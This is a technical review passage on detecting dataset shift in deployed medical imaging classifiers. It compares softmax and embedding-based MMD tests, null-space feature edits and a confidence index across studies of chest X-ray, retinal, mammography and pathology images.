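Roschewitz and colleagues tested the setup a hospital is most likely to use, an MMD test on embeddings from a fixed encoder. The deployed models detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from Spain (PadChest, two scanners) and classified breast density into four categories in mammograms from the United States (EMBED, six scanners). They also detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs from the United States, India and France, taken with devices ranging from high-quality scanners to phones. A longer version of the study, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta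 and colleagues, 2024), adds a second set of chest X-rays, from the RSNA pneumonia collection.

Across the two versions they compared five main encoders:

- a network with random weights
- a network trained with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs
- the deployed model's own encoder
- a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet without its labels
- a self-supervised network trained on the same type of medical image as the test data

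For the retinal photographs, the researchers added RetFound, a publicly available self-supervised model. They created each shift by changing the proportions of patients, scanners or diagnoses. They then drew 200 samples with the new proportions and counted how many raised an alarm.

These are the detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 current images. The encoder is the self-supervised network trained on ImageNet.

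| Shift | Softmax test | MMD on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% of patients | 100% | 65% |
| Women fall from 51% to 25% of patients | 5% | 100% |
| One scanner's share falls from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

The softmax test also detected prevalence shifts best in the other collections. On average across them all, encoder tests detected fewer than half of these shifts, even with 1,000 images. A rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% leaves most of the sample unchanged, and in the images that do change, the disease may affect only a few of a general encoder's coordinates.

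The softmax test did no better than chance at detecting changes in the share of women among patients, and Roschewitz and colleagues found the same on the RSNA X-rays. Self-supervised encoders detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The encoders were also better at detecting changes of scanner. In mammography, with 250 examinations, the softmax test detected 25% of scanner changes, while every encoder except the one with random weights detected at least 80%.

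The deployed model's own encoder was less sensitive than the self-supervised ones. When the share of women in the RSNA collection fell from 44% to 25%, tests on the deployed model's features and on those of the encoder trained with ImageNet labels both missed the change, even in large samples. Both failures fit the researchers' argument that training for one task skews the features towards it. The self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images.

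Because the encoders differed in what they detected, one reviewer asked Roschewitz and colleagues how a hospital could be sure that a self-supervised encoder represents the property that changes. They replied that every self-supervised encoder had detected covariate shifts better than the supervised ones. That is a good reason to choose a self-supervised encoder, but there could still be a property that all of them miss.

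#### Combining the two tests

Because the softmax and encoder tests detect different changes, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them in a detector called *Duo*. It runs one test per class on the outputs and one MMD test on the embeddings, then applies the Bonferroni correction across all the p-values. The significance threshold for each test is about 0.017 for a pneumonia model with two classes and 0.01 for a breast density model with four.

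A reviewer objected that Duo was not always the best detector, since one of its two parts sometimes did better alone. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that they meant average performance. Over the three PadChest shifts in the table, the average detection rate is 60% for the softmax test, 88% for the encoder test, and almost 100% for Duo. The stricter limits explain why one part can do better than Duo on a particular shift, but Duo avoids the very low rates that each part has on at least one shift.

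When nothing had changed, Duo raised an alarm in about 5% of runs on most collections, as intended. The rate was somewhat higher on mammograms because the softmax test raised too many alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to unequal class sizes and random differences between small samples, but a valid test allows for random differences. Another possible cause is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treated the four mammograms from each examination as independent images.

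The 5% figure does not include the alarms about real but harmless changes that Duo inherits from the encoder.

#### Identifying the type of shift

After an alarm, Roschewitz and colleagues use the same two signals to identify the kind of shift. Suppose 5% of the hospital's reference patients have pneumonia. The procedure first estimates the current prevalence from the model's outputs. If the estimate is 20%, it draws a new reference sample in which 20% of patients have pneumonia and compares the embeddings again.

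If the embeddings no longer differ after the adjustment, the extra pneumonia explains the alarm, and the procedure reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, the images have changed in some other way, which is a covariate shift. In that case, if the outputs differed before the adjustment but not after it, prevalence has probably changed as well, and the procedure reports a mixed shift. Otherwise it reports a covariate shift alone.

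With 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations), the procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. Knowing the type of shift helps the hospital choose a remedy, because adjusting the model's probabilities can correct for a prevalence shift but can make them much worse if the cause is a new scanner.

The estimate of prevalence is the weak point, because it assumes that images within each class look as they did before. The earlier pneumonia model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of the others. If a new scanner raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 21% while prevalence stays at 5%, the model flags 24% of images, the same share as it would at a prevalence of 20% on the old scanner. A procedure that used only these yes-or-no answers would estimate a prevalence of 20%, find that adjusting for it removed the difference in outputs,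 and wrongly report a mixed shift. Using full probabilities makes this error less likely, because the new scanner would have to change their whole distribution in the same way as a rise in prevalence.

Even when its answer is correct, the procedure cannot separate a change of scanner from a change of patients, and neither finding shows whether the model has become less accurate. Another reviewer pointed out that Roschewitz and colleagues had not tested any automatic correction, so the practical benefit of knowing the type of change remained unproven.

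### Why the rankings differ

The choice of shifts has the largest effect on the results. In the PadChest results, the encoder test trails the softmax test by 35 points on pneumonia and leads it by 95 points on patient sex, with the same X-rays and sample size. An overall average therefore depends heavily on which shifts the researchers include. Rabanser and colleagues included an attack on the classifier and several changes to the class shares, which favour the softmax test. Most shifts in the retinal study changed the patients or the image quality. Even shifts with the same name can differ in difficulty, since a patient's sex is often apparent in a chest X-ray but not in a retinal photograph.

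Encoder quality also matters. On the RSNA X-rays, a test using a supervised encoder missed a change in the share of women, but the same test detected it reliably with a self-supervised encoder, which was better than any encoder Rabanser and colleagues had.

The choice of statistical test can also change the ranking. When Rabanser and colleagues ran an MMD test on the softmax outputs instead of one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class, the detection rate at 1,000 images fell from 70% to 50%. That was the lowest rate among the six representations they tested with MMD, so the softmax outputs ranked first only when paired with the per-class tests. Koch and colleagues attribute part of the softmax test's weakness in their study to the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary when the class probabilities rise and fall together. With five grades, the test for at least one grade needed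 a p-value of 0.01 or lower to signal a shift.

The studies also use "MMD" for different methods. The retinal study trained a deep kernel on a limited number of reference and current images, while Roschewitz and colleagues used pretrained encoders. So the deep kernel's poor results are no evidence against MMD on a good pretrained encoder.

### What a high detection rate leaves out

All three studies count an alarm as a success if the images have changed, regardless of how the change affects the classifier. A test that raised an alarm at every change, however trivial, would therefore have a perfect detection rate but be of little use to the hospital.

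The retinal study provides enough information to check how much this matters. Koch and colleagues report the model's performance in each subgroup. The current sample came entirely from one subgroup, so the model's performance in that subgroup is also its performance under the shift. The exception is images too poor to grade, which have no correct answers.

| Current sample | Correct grade | Referable cases found |
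|---|---|---|
| All patients (reference) | 87% | 66% |
| Adequate image quality only | 84% | 66% |
| Other eye diseases only | 84% | 82% |
| African descent only | 83% | 63% |
| Women only | 88% | 66% |
| Latin American only | 87% | 66% |
| White only | 90% | 54% |
| Asian only | 90% | 60% |

Accuracy fell in three of these seven shifts: lower image quality, other eye diseases and patients of African descent. With enough training data, the domain classifier detected all three in every run. But it also detected the shifts to White and Asian patients in every run, the shift to Latin American patients in nearly every run, and the shift to women in 79% of runs. An alarm from this classifier, the best detector in the study, was therefore almost no help in telling whether accuracy had fallen.

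The two shifts that only the domain classifier detected, to women and to Latin American patients, barely changed the model's performance. The study counts these as misses by the softmax test, but a hospital monitoring performance would not have wanted an alarm. On the occluded digits, however, the softmax test usually raised no alarm even though accuracy fell by more than three points.

Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on the performance measure. For White patients the model gives the right grade more often than average, but it finds only 54% of referable cases. For patients with other eye diseases its grades are less accurate, but it finds 82% of referable cases. A screening programme concerned mainly with missed disease would call the first shift harmful and the second harmless, while judging by overall accuracy would reverse both conclusions. Koch and colleagues acknowledge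 that a shift need not lead to poor performance, which they call an important limitation, and they recommend investigating each alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues also report some true accuracies and use their sorting method to label shifts as harmful or harmless, but their average detection rates combine both. Roschewitz and colleagues report no task performance under any of their shifts, so their results cannot show how many of the encoders' detections would have warned of a real problem.

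Simple arithmetic suggests that many of them might not. If a shift changes only the mix of two groups, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\text{change in one group's share}\times\text{gap in accuracy between the groups}.$$

In PadChest, the share of women fell by 26 percentage points. If the pneumonia model were three points less accurate for men than for women, the gap Koch and colleagues found in their retinal model, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points. The standard error of an accuracy near 90% on 1,000 labelled images is about 0.9 points, so a hospital could easily miss this drop even with all the labels. The encoder test raised an alarm in every run with 1,000 images. In the PadChest scanner shift, one scanner's share fell by 17 points, and even a ten-point accuracy gap between the scanners would lower overall accuracy by only 1.7 points.

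The real gaps may be larger, and researchers could measure them. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses EMBED and the same three sources of retinal photographs to examine classifiers under changes of equipment and location, so the necessary labels exist. Before comparing detectors on aerial photographs, Almansour and Tonguz found that the shift reduced the classifier's accuracy, so their detection rates for that shift measure how often each test warned of a real loss.

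## An experiment that changes the features and leaves every output the same

In the three comparison studies, a change in the images could affect the embeddings, the model's outputs and its accuracy at the same time, which made it hard to tell what an alarm meant. Badea and colleagues separated these effects. They edited the features inside X-ray classifiers, first in ways that left every output the same and then in ways designed to shift the outputs. Finally, they altered the X-rays in 30 ways and used labels to measure how much worse the classifiers became.

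Their two main classifiers are publicly available DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection of chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into 1,024 features, from which its head computes 18 logits. A patient can have several findings at once, so each logit becomes a separate probability. The researchers tested both networks on images from a third collection and measured performance on five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

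### Directions that the head ignores

A head with two input features, one output and weights (2, 1) computes a score equal to twice the first feature plus the second. An image with features (3, 1) has a score of 7. If the first feature rises by 1 and the second falls by 2, the features become (4, −1) and the score is still 7. Adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the features leaves the score the same, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The set of all feature changes that leave a head's outputs the same is its *null space*.

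Any head with more features than outputs has such directions. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the null space as the number of features minus the rank of the head, which is the number of linearly independent outputs. If the features of two images differ only within the null space, their logits are identical, and so is any score computed from the logits alone. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, whose null space must therefore have at least 1,048 dimensions.

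For the five findings in the X-ray study, the null space has 1,024 − 5 = 1,019 dimensions. For the complete head, it has 1,013 dimensions rather than the expected 1,024 − 18 = 1,006, because seven of the 18 outputs, including those for emphysema, nodules and masses, have weights so close to zero that they produce the same value for every image. Badea and colleagues advise removing such outputs from any monitor. Including these seven in a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test from 0.0045 to 0.0028, even though they cannot change.

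To find the part of a direction $v$ that the head ignores, they used the formula

$$v_{\mathrm{null}}=v-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wv,$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per output. The product $Wv$ is the change in the logits that $v$ causes. The subtracted term is the smallest feature change with the same effect on the logits, so what remains has no effect on them. The symbol $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which takes the place of an ordinary inverse when some rows contribute nothing, as with the seven inactive outputs.

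In the two-feature head, moving the features by (1, 0) raises the score by 2, and $WW^{\top}$ is 2² + 1² = 5. The subtracted term is therefore (2, 1) × 2/5 = (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting this from (1, 0) leaves (0.2, −0.4), which is 0.2 × (1, −2).

### Editing only the features

Badea and colleagues started from the direction along which the reference features vary most and removed the part that affects any of the 18 outputs. They added what was left to the features of every image in three sizes, the largest equal to the typical distance between an image's features and the average. Doing this for two networks gave six edits. For each edit, they ran one MMD test on the features, reduced to 64 principal components, and another on the five logits. Each test compared 200 cases with 200 others and used 999 shuffles.

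No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, and the Brier score changed by less than one ten-billionth. The feature test raised an alarm for all six edits, and the logit test raised none.

The researchers repeated the experiment with edits built from the 8th, 32nd and 64th components and from a random direction, this time holding only the five studied outputs fixed. Every test gave a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles, so the first result did not depend on an unusually easy direction. The original edits also moved the features by plausible amounts, since their MMD values fell within the range that the altered X-rays later produced. The test missed only the edits described earlier, which lay entirely outside the 64 components.

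PCA can keep directions that have no effect on the head's predictions, because it selects components by variance. In ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues examined the direction that raises all logits equally and so never changes the softmax probabilities. It overlapped most with the highest-variance component, which PCA keeps first.

The experiment edits the features directly, so a real X-ray might never produce the edited values. It proves that an alarm can occur without any output changing, but it cannot show how often this happens in a hospital.

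### Editing the outputs

For the reverse experiment, Badea and colleagues chose a change $d$ in the logits and calculated the smallest feature change that produces it:

$$\Delta h=W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}d.$$

In the two-feature head, moving the features by (0.4, 0.2) raises the score by 1. In the real networks, the experiment raised all five logits by 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Raising a logit by 1 changes a probability of 10% to 23%.

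They also repeated both experiments on two newer networks, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, both pretrained on everyday photographs. They left the networks unchanged except for new heads, which they trained to recognise the five findings. The numbers of alarms were as follows.

| Edit | Networks | Feature test | Logit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | Two DenseNets | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Features only | Two newer networks | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
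| Outputs raised | Two DenseNets | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Outputs raised | Two newer networks | 0 of 6 | All 4 of the larger edits |

The first kind of edit gave similar results in all four networks, but the results of the second kind differed. In the newer networks, raising the logits by 0.5 or 1 worsened the Brier score and set off the logit test every time, while the feature test missed all six edits. In the DenseNets, the feature test did better than the logit test, even though the researchers had designed the edits to change the outputs.

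The misses are consistent with the rule from the worked example that any shift in the outputs must also exist in the full features. The test used only 64 of the 320 or 384 components in the newer networks, so much of the shift may have been in the rest. Even within the 64, the shift may have been too small to stand out among 200 cases, since each edit was the smallest that would move the logits by the chosen amount. The DenseNets' different behaviour is harder to explain, but their logits may normally vary more from image to image, which would make the same rise stand out less.

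These edits add the same amount to every patient's logit for a given finding, so they can't change the patients' ranking or the AUC. In the DenseNets, the Brier score rose by at most 0.00135, from a starting value of about 0.056. The reverse experiment therefore tests whether a monitor detects a change in the outputs, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a model that had begun to confuse sick and healthy patients.

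### Thirty altered versions of the X-rays

The researchers then altered the images themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a blacked-out centre, each at three strengths. With two DenseNets, this gave 60 cases. The feature test raised an alarm in 58 of them (97%) and the logit test in 31 (52%). At a stricter threshold of 1%, the rates fell to 90% and 42%, so the gap does not depend on the usual threshold of 5%.

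The feature test's reference cases came from the same 2,000 images that the researchers had used to calculate the 64 components, which might have distorted its p-values and made it prone to false alarms. To check, they ran the test on unaltered images, comparing reference images first with one another and then with unaltered images from the monitoring set. In each check, both the feature test and the logit test raised one or two alarms in 30 runs per network. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate. Two alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%, though even 22% is far below 97%.

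The researchers measured how much of the movement in the features could affect the logits. They compared each image's features before and after alteration and split the difference into a part that the head uses and a part that it ignores. In the two-feature head, suppose an alteration moves the features by (1, −1). The score rises by 1, so the used part is (0.4, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.2. The whole movement has a squared length of 2, so the head uses 10% of it and ignores 90%.

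In the DenseNets, 86–87% of the feature movement under a typical alteration had no effect on the five studied outputs, though some of it may have affected the six other active outputs. If the alterations had moved the features in random directions, only 5/1,024 of the movement, or about 0.5%, would have affected the five outputs. The actual share was about 13%, more than 25 times as much, so the alterations favoured the directions that matter to the diagnosis. Still, most of the movement was in other directions, where a feature test can detect it and a logit test cannot. The percentages measure distance in the original features, whereas the test rescales the 64 components, so they do not give the share of each alarm that came from these other directions.

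The results were similar for the newer networks, where the feature test raised an alarm in 57 of 60 cases and the logit test in 36. The damage was often tiny. In ConvNeXtV2-Atto, half of the 30 alterations either lowered the Brier score or raised it by no more than 0.0006. The feature test still raised an alarm for 28 of the 30, which must include at least 13 of the 15 least harmful.

These changes are all artificial, and Badea and colleagues do not present them as simulations of any particular hospital or scanner. A real scanner replacement or a new group of patients could produce a different mix of harmful and harmless alarms.

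### Which signal predicts harm

The size of a shift might indicate how much performance has fallen, which a yes-or-no alarm does not. To test this, Badea and colleagues took nine signals that need no labels and used each in a simple regression to predict harm. They fitted each regression on nine kinds of alteration in one DenseNet, then used it to predict the harm from a tenth kind in the other DenseNet. The baseline always predicted the average harm from the first nine kinds.

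For the Brier score, the best signal was the shift in the average predicted probabilities, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for the baseline. The shift in the average logits and an MMD on the probabilities also beat the baseline after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither feature-based signal did, with average errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164. Keeping more components made the test slightly more sensitive but gave no reliable advantage over the baseline.

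The ranking of the signals changed when the researchers measured harm differently. The table shows each signal's average error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often patients have the finding. F1, computed at a fixed threshold, combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have the finding) and recall (the share of patients with the finding who are flagged).

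| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, shift in average | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Features, MMD | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Logits, shift in average | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Probabilities, shift in average | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

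The average probability is the best predictor in the first two columns and the worst in the last two, where the MMD on the features is best. For the AUC, however, the MMD on the features is only slightly better than an MMD on the logits or the probabilities (0.57 against 0.59). So the outputs carry information about the AUC, but most of it is lost when the monitor averages them. The features have a clearer advantage for F1. The researchers planned only the Brier comparison in advance and ran no significance tests on the other columns.

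#### Why the measure changes the ranking

A change in the average predicted probability does not reliably show whether the AUC has changed. Suppose a sick patient has a predicted probability of 0.40 and a healthy one 0.10. The average is 0.25, the AUC is 1 and the Brier score is 0.185. If a shift halves both probabilities, the average falls to 0.125 and the Brier score worsens to 0.321, but the AUC stays at 1 because the sick patient still ranks first. If a shift swaps the two probabilities, the AUC falls to 0 and the Brier score worsens to 0.485, but the average stays at 0.25.

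F1 depends on which probabilities cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, halving the two probabilities leaves F1 at 1, because the model still flags only the sick patient. With a threshold of 0.30, the model flags nobody after the halving, and F1 drops from 1 to 0. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that incorrect probabilities can produce a better expected F1 than correct ones, so a change in F1 doesn't reliably show whether the probabilities have become less accurate.

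The link between the average probability and the Brier score is partly arithmetic. If a shift changes a patient's probability from $p$ to $p+\Delta$ and the outcome $y$ is 0 or 1, the squared error changes by

$$(p+\Delta-y)^2-(p-y)^2=\Delta^2+2\Delta(p-y).$$

If $\Delta$ is the same for everyone and the average prediction was correct beforehand, the last term averages to zero and the Brier score rises by exactly $\Delta^2$. A uniform error of 0.1 adds 0.01. Badea and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, though they note the relation is not exact in real data, where $\Delta$ differs between patients. The signal's close tie to the Brier score gives it an advantage in predicting that score, but this advantage would not carry over to other kinds of harm.

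The quality of the models also limits what these rankings can show. The researchers had required an average AUC of at least 0.75 on the new images, but the DenseNets reached only 0.733 and 0.714. Their plan did not cover the case in which both failed, so they kept both and narrowed their claims. The null-space result is unaffected because it follows from algebra, but a stronger model might lose accuracy in different ways and change the rankings. For the newer networks, which had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772, the average probability was again the best predictor of Brier harm, with a ratio of 0.40. This time the feature signals also beat the baseline, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, so features do not always predict Brier harm poorly.

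### Ignored directions can still accompany errors

Features can predict a fall in the AUC even though most of their movement has no effect on the outputs. Badea and colleagues split the average feature shift into a used part, which affects the outputs, and an ignored part, which doesn't. The ignored part was slightly better at predicting AUC loss (a ratio of about 0.66, against 0.72 for the used part), although it cannot have caused the loss. A stronger blur or heavier noise probably moves both parts further, so the ignored part reflects how severe the alteration was.

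Ignored directions can also reveal that an image is unlike those the model learned from. Suppose patients with features near (3, 1) in the two-feature head have pneumonia, and images of an unfamiliar implant have features near (4, −1). Both get a score of about 7, and only the ignored direction distinguishes them. If implant images become more common, the model will call more healthy patients sick, and a test on the features could detect the implants directly.

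Zöngür and colleagues found something close to this in ResNet-50. They split its features into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that barely affects them, then used each to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For images very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures, the barely used part had an AUC of 93%, compared with 88% for all the features and 76% for the strongly used part. Their explanation is that training pushes all images, including unfamiliar ones, towards the known classes in the directions that the head uses. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data more closely, the barely used part did worst, at 68%.

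In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) removed the 512 main components from an image's features and measured how far the remainder lay from that of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Confidence combined with this distance ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. Some gains were very small, and the remainder is not strictly a null space, since one of the networks has fewer features than classes and its head can use every direction. But the result shows that a model's features contain information about its individual errors that its confidence leaves out.

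### What carries over to a separate encoder

Badea and colleagues monitored the deployed model's own features, reduced to 64 components. Unlike Roschewitz and colleagues, they did not compare these features with a separate monitoring encoder, so their experiment isolates one way a test on a network's features can raise a false alarm.

The same problem should be at least as common with a separate encoder, since nothing ties its embeddings to the diagnosis. The encoder can also respond to details that the deployed model discards in its early layers, before they reach its features.

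In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed how much networks differ in the information they discard. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image until one network's late layers responded to it almost exactly as they did to a natural photograph. That network put both images in the same class, but other networks generally could not recognise the artificial one. This was true of both supervised and self-supervised networks. The artificial images often look like noise to people too, so they are far from anything a hospital would encounter, but they show that we can't assume two good networks ignore the same changes.

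A feature test doesn't use the head, so the features of ConvNeXtV2-Atto, one of the newer networks, would have raised the same 28 alarms in 30 alterations if a hospital had used them to monitor one of the DenseNets. Tests on the DenseNets' own logits detected only about half of the same alterations. Finding out how many of the 28 alarms were useful would require comparing each one with the DenseNets' losses.

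Other results do not transfer to an outside encoder. The 86–87% figure describes two particular networks under a particular set of alterations, and it has no direct equivalent here because the deployed model's head doesn't use the outside encoder's embeddings. Neither kind of feature edit alters the X-rays, so an outside encoder would produce identical embeddings before and after. A test on those embeddings would correctly raise no alarm when only the features changed, but it would also miss every output change the edits caused. A faulty software update could lead to the same missed failure in practice, by changing the deployed model while the images stay the same.

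### What each alarm should trigger

Badea and colleagues recommend three layers of monitoring, each with its own response. If a test on the images or features raises an alarm while the outputs stay stable, the hospital should look for a cause in the scanner settings, the image processing, the mix of devices or the routing of images to the model. They advise against withdrawing or retraining the model on that evidence alone. They reserve human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version for cases where the outputs also change, labels show that performance has fallen, or a rule agreed in advance applies. Once labels arrive, the hospital can check whether discrimination and calibration have changed.

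The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a similar division, with one hypothesis test for changes in the data and another for loss of performance. A hospital also has to decide who will respond. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care, in which each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

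The layered approach works less well when a failure leaves the outputs looking normal. Under these rules, a hospital with the reversing scanner from the worked example would inspect the scanner but keep using the model until the labels arrived, perhaps for months. The delay would be considerably shorter if every such inspection included the quick check on 20 labelled images.

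## Pathology slides from two new hospitals: similar alarms, opposite results

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) studied a change that happens in practice, the arrival of images from a new hospital, rather than artificial alterations like those Badea and colleagues made to X-rays. They compared two such hospitals with a reference group and used labels to measure the model's performance at each. Both hospitals had very large shift scores, but the model performed much worse at only one.

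The deployed model, PathGen-CLIP, learned from 1.6 million pathology images paired with text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it classifies an image by comparing the two kinds of embedding. Guan and Zhou gave it one short description of a tumour patch and one of a normal patch. With every embedding scaled to length 1, the predicted probability of a tumour is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,z\cdot(t_{\mathrm{tumour}}-t_{\mathrm{normal}})}},$$

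where $z$ is the image's embedding (512 numbers), $t_{\mathrm{tumour}}$ and $t_{\mathrm{normal}}$ are the embeddings of the descriptions, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale factor. The probability is above 0.5 when the image is more similar to the tumour description.

The images come from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Some of the slides show breast cancer that has spread. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, divides the slides into small patches labelled as tumour or normal. The reference sample was 33,560 patches from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. The first new hospital supplied 34,904 patches from a Hamamatsu scanner, and the second supplied 85,054 from a Philips scanner. PathGen-CLIP had not trained on any of these images.

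### Shift scores and performance

Guan and Zhou measured the shift in the image embeddings with MMD, the Wasserstein distance, the Mahalanobis distance, and the AUC of a simple domain classifier. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum average distance that the points of one sample must move to match the other. The Mahalanobis distance measures a difference relative to the reference sample's spread in the same direction.

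These measures have different scales, so the researchers put them on a common one. They drew 20 random batches of 5,000 patches from the reference sample, scored each batch against the whole sample and averaged the results. They then scored 20 batches from each new hospital against the same sample and divided each score by that average. If the reference batches had an average MMD of 0.002, a new hospital's batch with an MMD of 0.05 would have a scaled score of 25.

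| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 × baseline | about 25 × baseline |
| Wasserstein distance | about 25 × baseline | about 25 × baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 × baseline | about 270 × baseline |
| Classifier's AUC | about 2 × baseline | about 2 × baseline |
| Change in PathGen-CLIP's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The classifier's ratio looks small because it has a ceiling. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1, so a ratio of about 2 means the classifier could distinguish both hospitals from the reference almost perfectly.

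The harmless shift at the second hospital was about twice as large, by Mahalanobis distance, as the harmful shift at the first. Any threshold low enough to raise an alarm for the harmful shift would also have raised one for the harmless shift.

Every score was so high partly because the baseline contains only the random variation between a batch and the sample it came from, and leaves out the normal differences between hospitals. This random variation shrinks as batches grow, so larger batches would probably give the same hospital an even higher score. Comparing each reference hospital with the other two would have given some idea of how much hospitals normally differ, at least among those with the same type of scanner.

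Embeddings from other pathology encoders also depend strongly on which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten encoders it examined tend to place images from the same medical centre close together. In nine of them, the centre affected which images were neighbours more than the type of cancer did. A monitor that uses such an encoder will probably raise an alarm whenever slides arrive from a new hospital, whether or not the deployed model performs well on them.

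The embeddings in this study came from the deployed model itself, and the second hospital still caused a false alarm, so using the model's own embeddings does not by itself prevent false alarms. As in the X-ray classifiers, most directions in the embedding space have no effect on the prediction. Here the prediction depends only on the direction from the normal description to the tumour description.

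### The same hospitals with other models

Another model did lose accuracy at the second hospital. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 trained on the three reference hospitals was 97% accurate on new patches from those hospitals, 79% at the first new hospital and 67% at the second. It therefore did worse at the second new hospital than at the first, the reverse of PathGen-CLIP. The accuracy of such networks at the second hospital varies by several points between training runs, so the exact drop is uncertain, but a drop of about 30 points is far larger than that variation.

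*Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides an even closer comparison, between two classifiers trained on identical embeddings from Phikon, a pathology encoder. At the second new hospital, a Gaussian process classifier classified 97.3% of patches correctly and a small neural network 81.1%. An MMD test on the Phikon embeddings would give the same result for both classifiers.

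### An index of the model's confidence

Guan and Zhou also looked at the predicted probabilities. At the reference hospitals, most normal patches had a tumour probability near 0 and most tumour patches had one near 1. At the first new hospital, the two groups overlapped heavily around 0.5, while at the second they stayed well apart. A hospital without labels can't draw these two groups separately, but it can measure how far the probabilities lie from 0.5. The *confidence-based degradation index* does this:

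$$\mathrm{CDI}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-0.5\rvert.$$

The index is 0 if every probability is 0.5, and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. Suppose four reference patches have tumour probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20. Their distances from 0.5 are 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, which average 0.3875, so the index is twice that, 0.775. Four patches from a new hospital have probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.30. Their average distance is 0.10 and the index is 0.20, a fall of 0.575.

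A second version of the index subtracts the average entropy of the predictions from 1. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5. For the same eight patches, this version falls from 0.51 to 0.04.

In the real data, the first version of the index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first new hospital, where the AUC dropped, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the second, where the AUC improved slightly. The entropy version moved in the same directions. Guan and Zhou conclude that a test on the inputs can give an early warning, while the index is better at showing whether performance has fallen.

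The direction of the change mattered here, because a softmax test, which ignores direction, would have raised an alarm at both hospitals. With samples of 5,000 and 33,560 patches, the test raises an alarm if the share of patches below some probability differs between the samples by about 0.022. A change of 0.09 in the index requires a difference of at least 0.045, and even the smallest fall at the first hospital, 0.05, requires at least 0.025.

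The size of the change was less informative. If confidence is the probability given to the predicted class, the index equals twice the average confidence minus 1, so a fall of 0.05 to 0.06 in the index means that average confidence fell by only about three percentage points. Accuracy probably fell much more. In data like the worked example's, with two normal distributions of equal spread and the best threshold, a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.65 reduces accuracy from 82% to 61%.

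### How much two hospitals can prove

The index moved in the right direction in all 40 batches, but these are not 40 independent tests, because each set of 20 came from one hospital. At the first hospital, the 20 batches of 5,000 patches were drawn from a pool of 34,904, so each patch appears about three times on average. The close agreement between batches shows that Guan and Zhou measured the index precisely on these patches, but it doesn't show what would happen at a third hospital. An index unrelated to performance would have a one in four chance of moving in the right direction at both hospitals.

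The patches are not independent either. According to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), each hospital contributed only ten slides, so all 85,054 patches from the second new hospital come from ten pieces of tissue. A few unusual slides could affect every batch. The hospitals also differ in staining, patients and scanners, so the results don't show which difference caused the loss.

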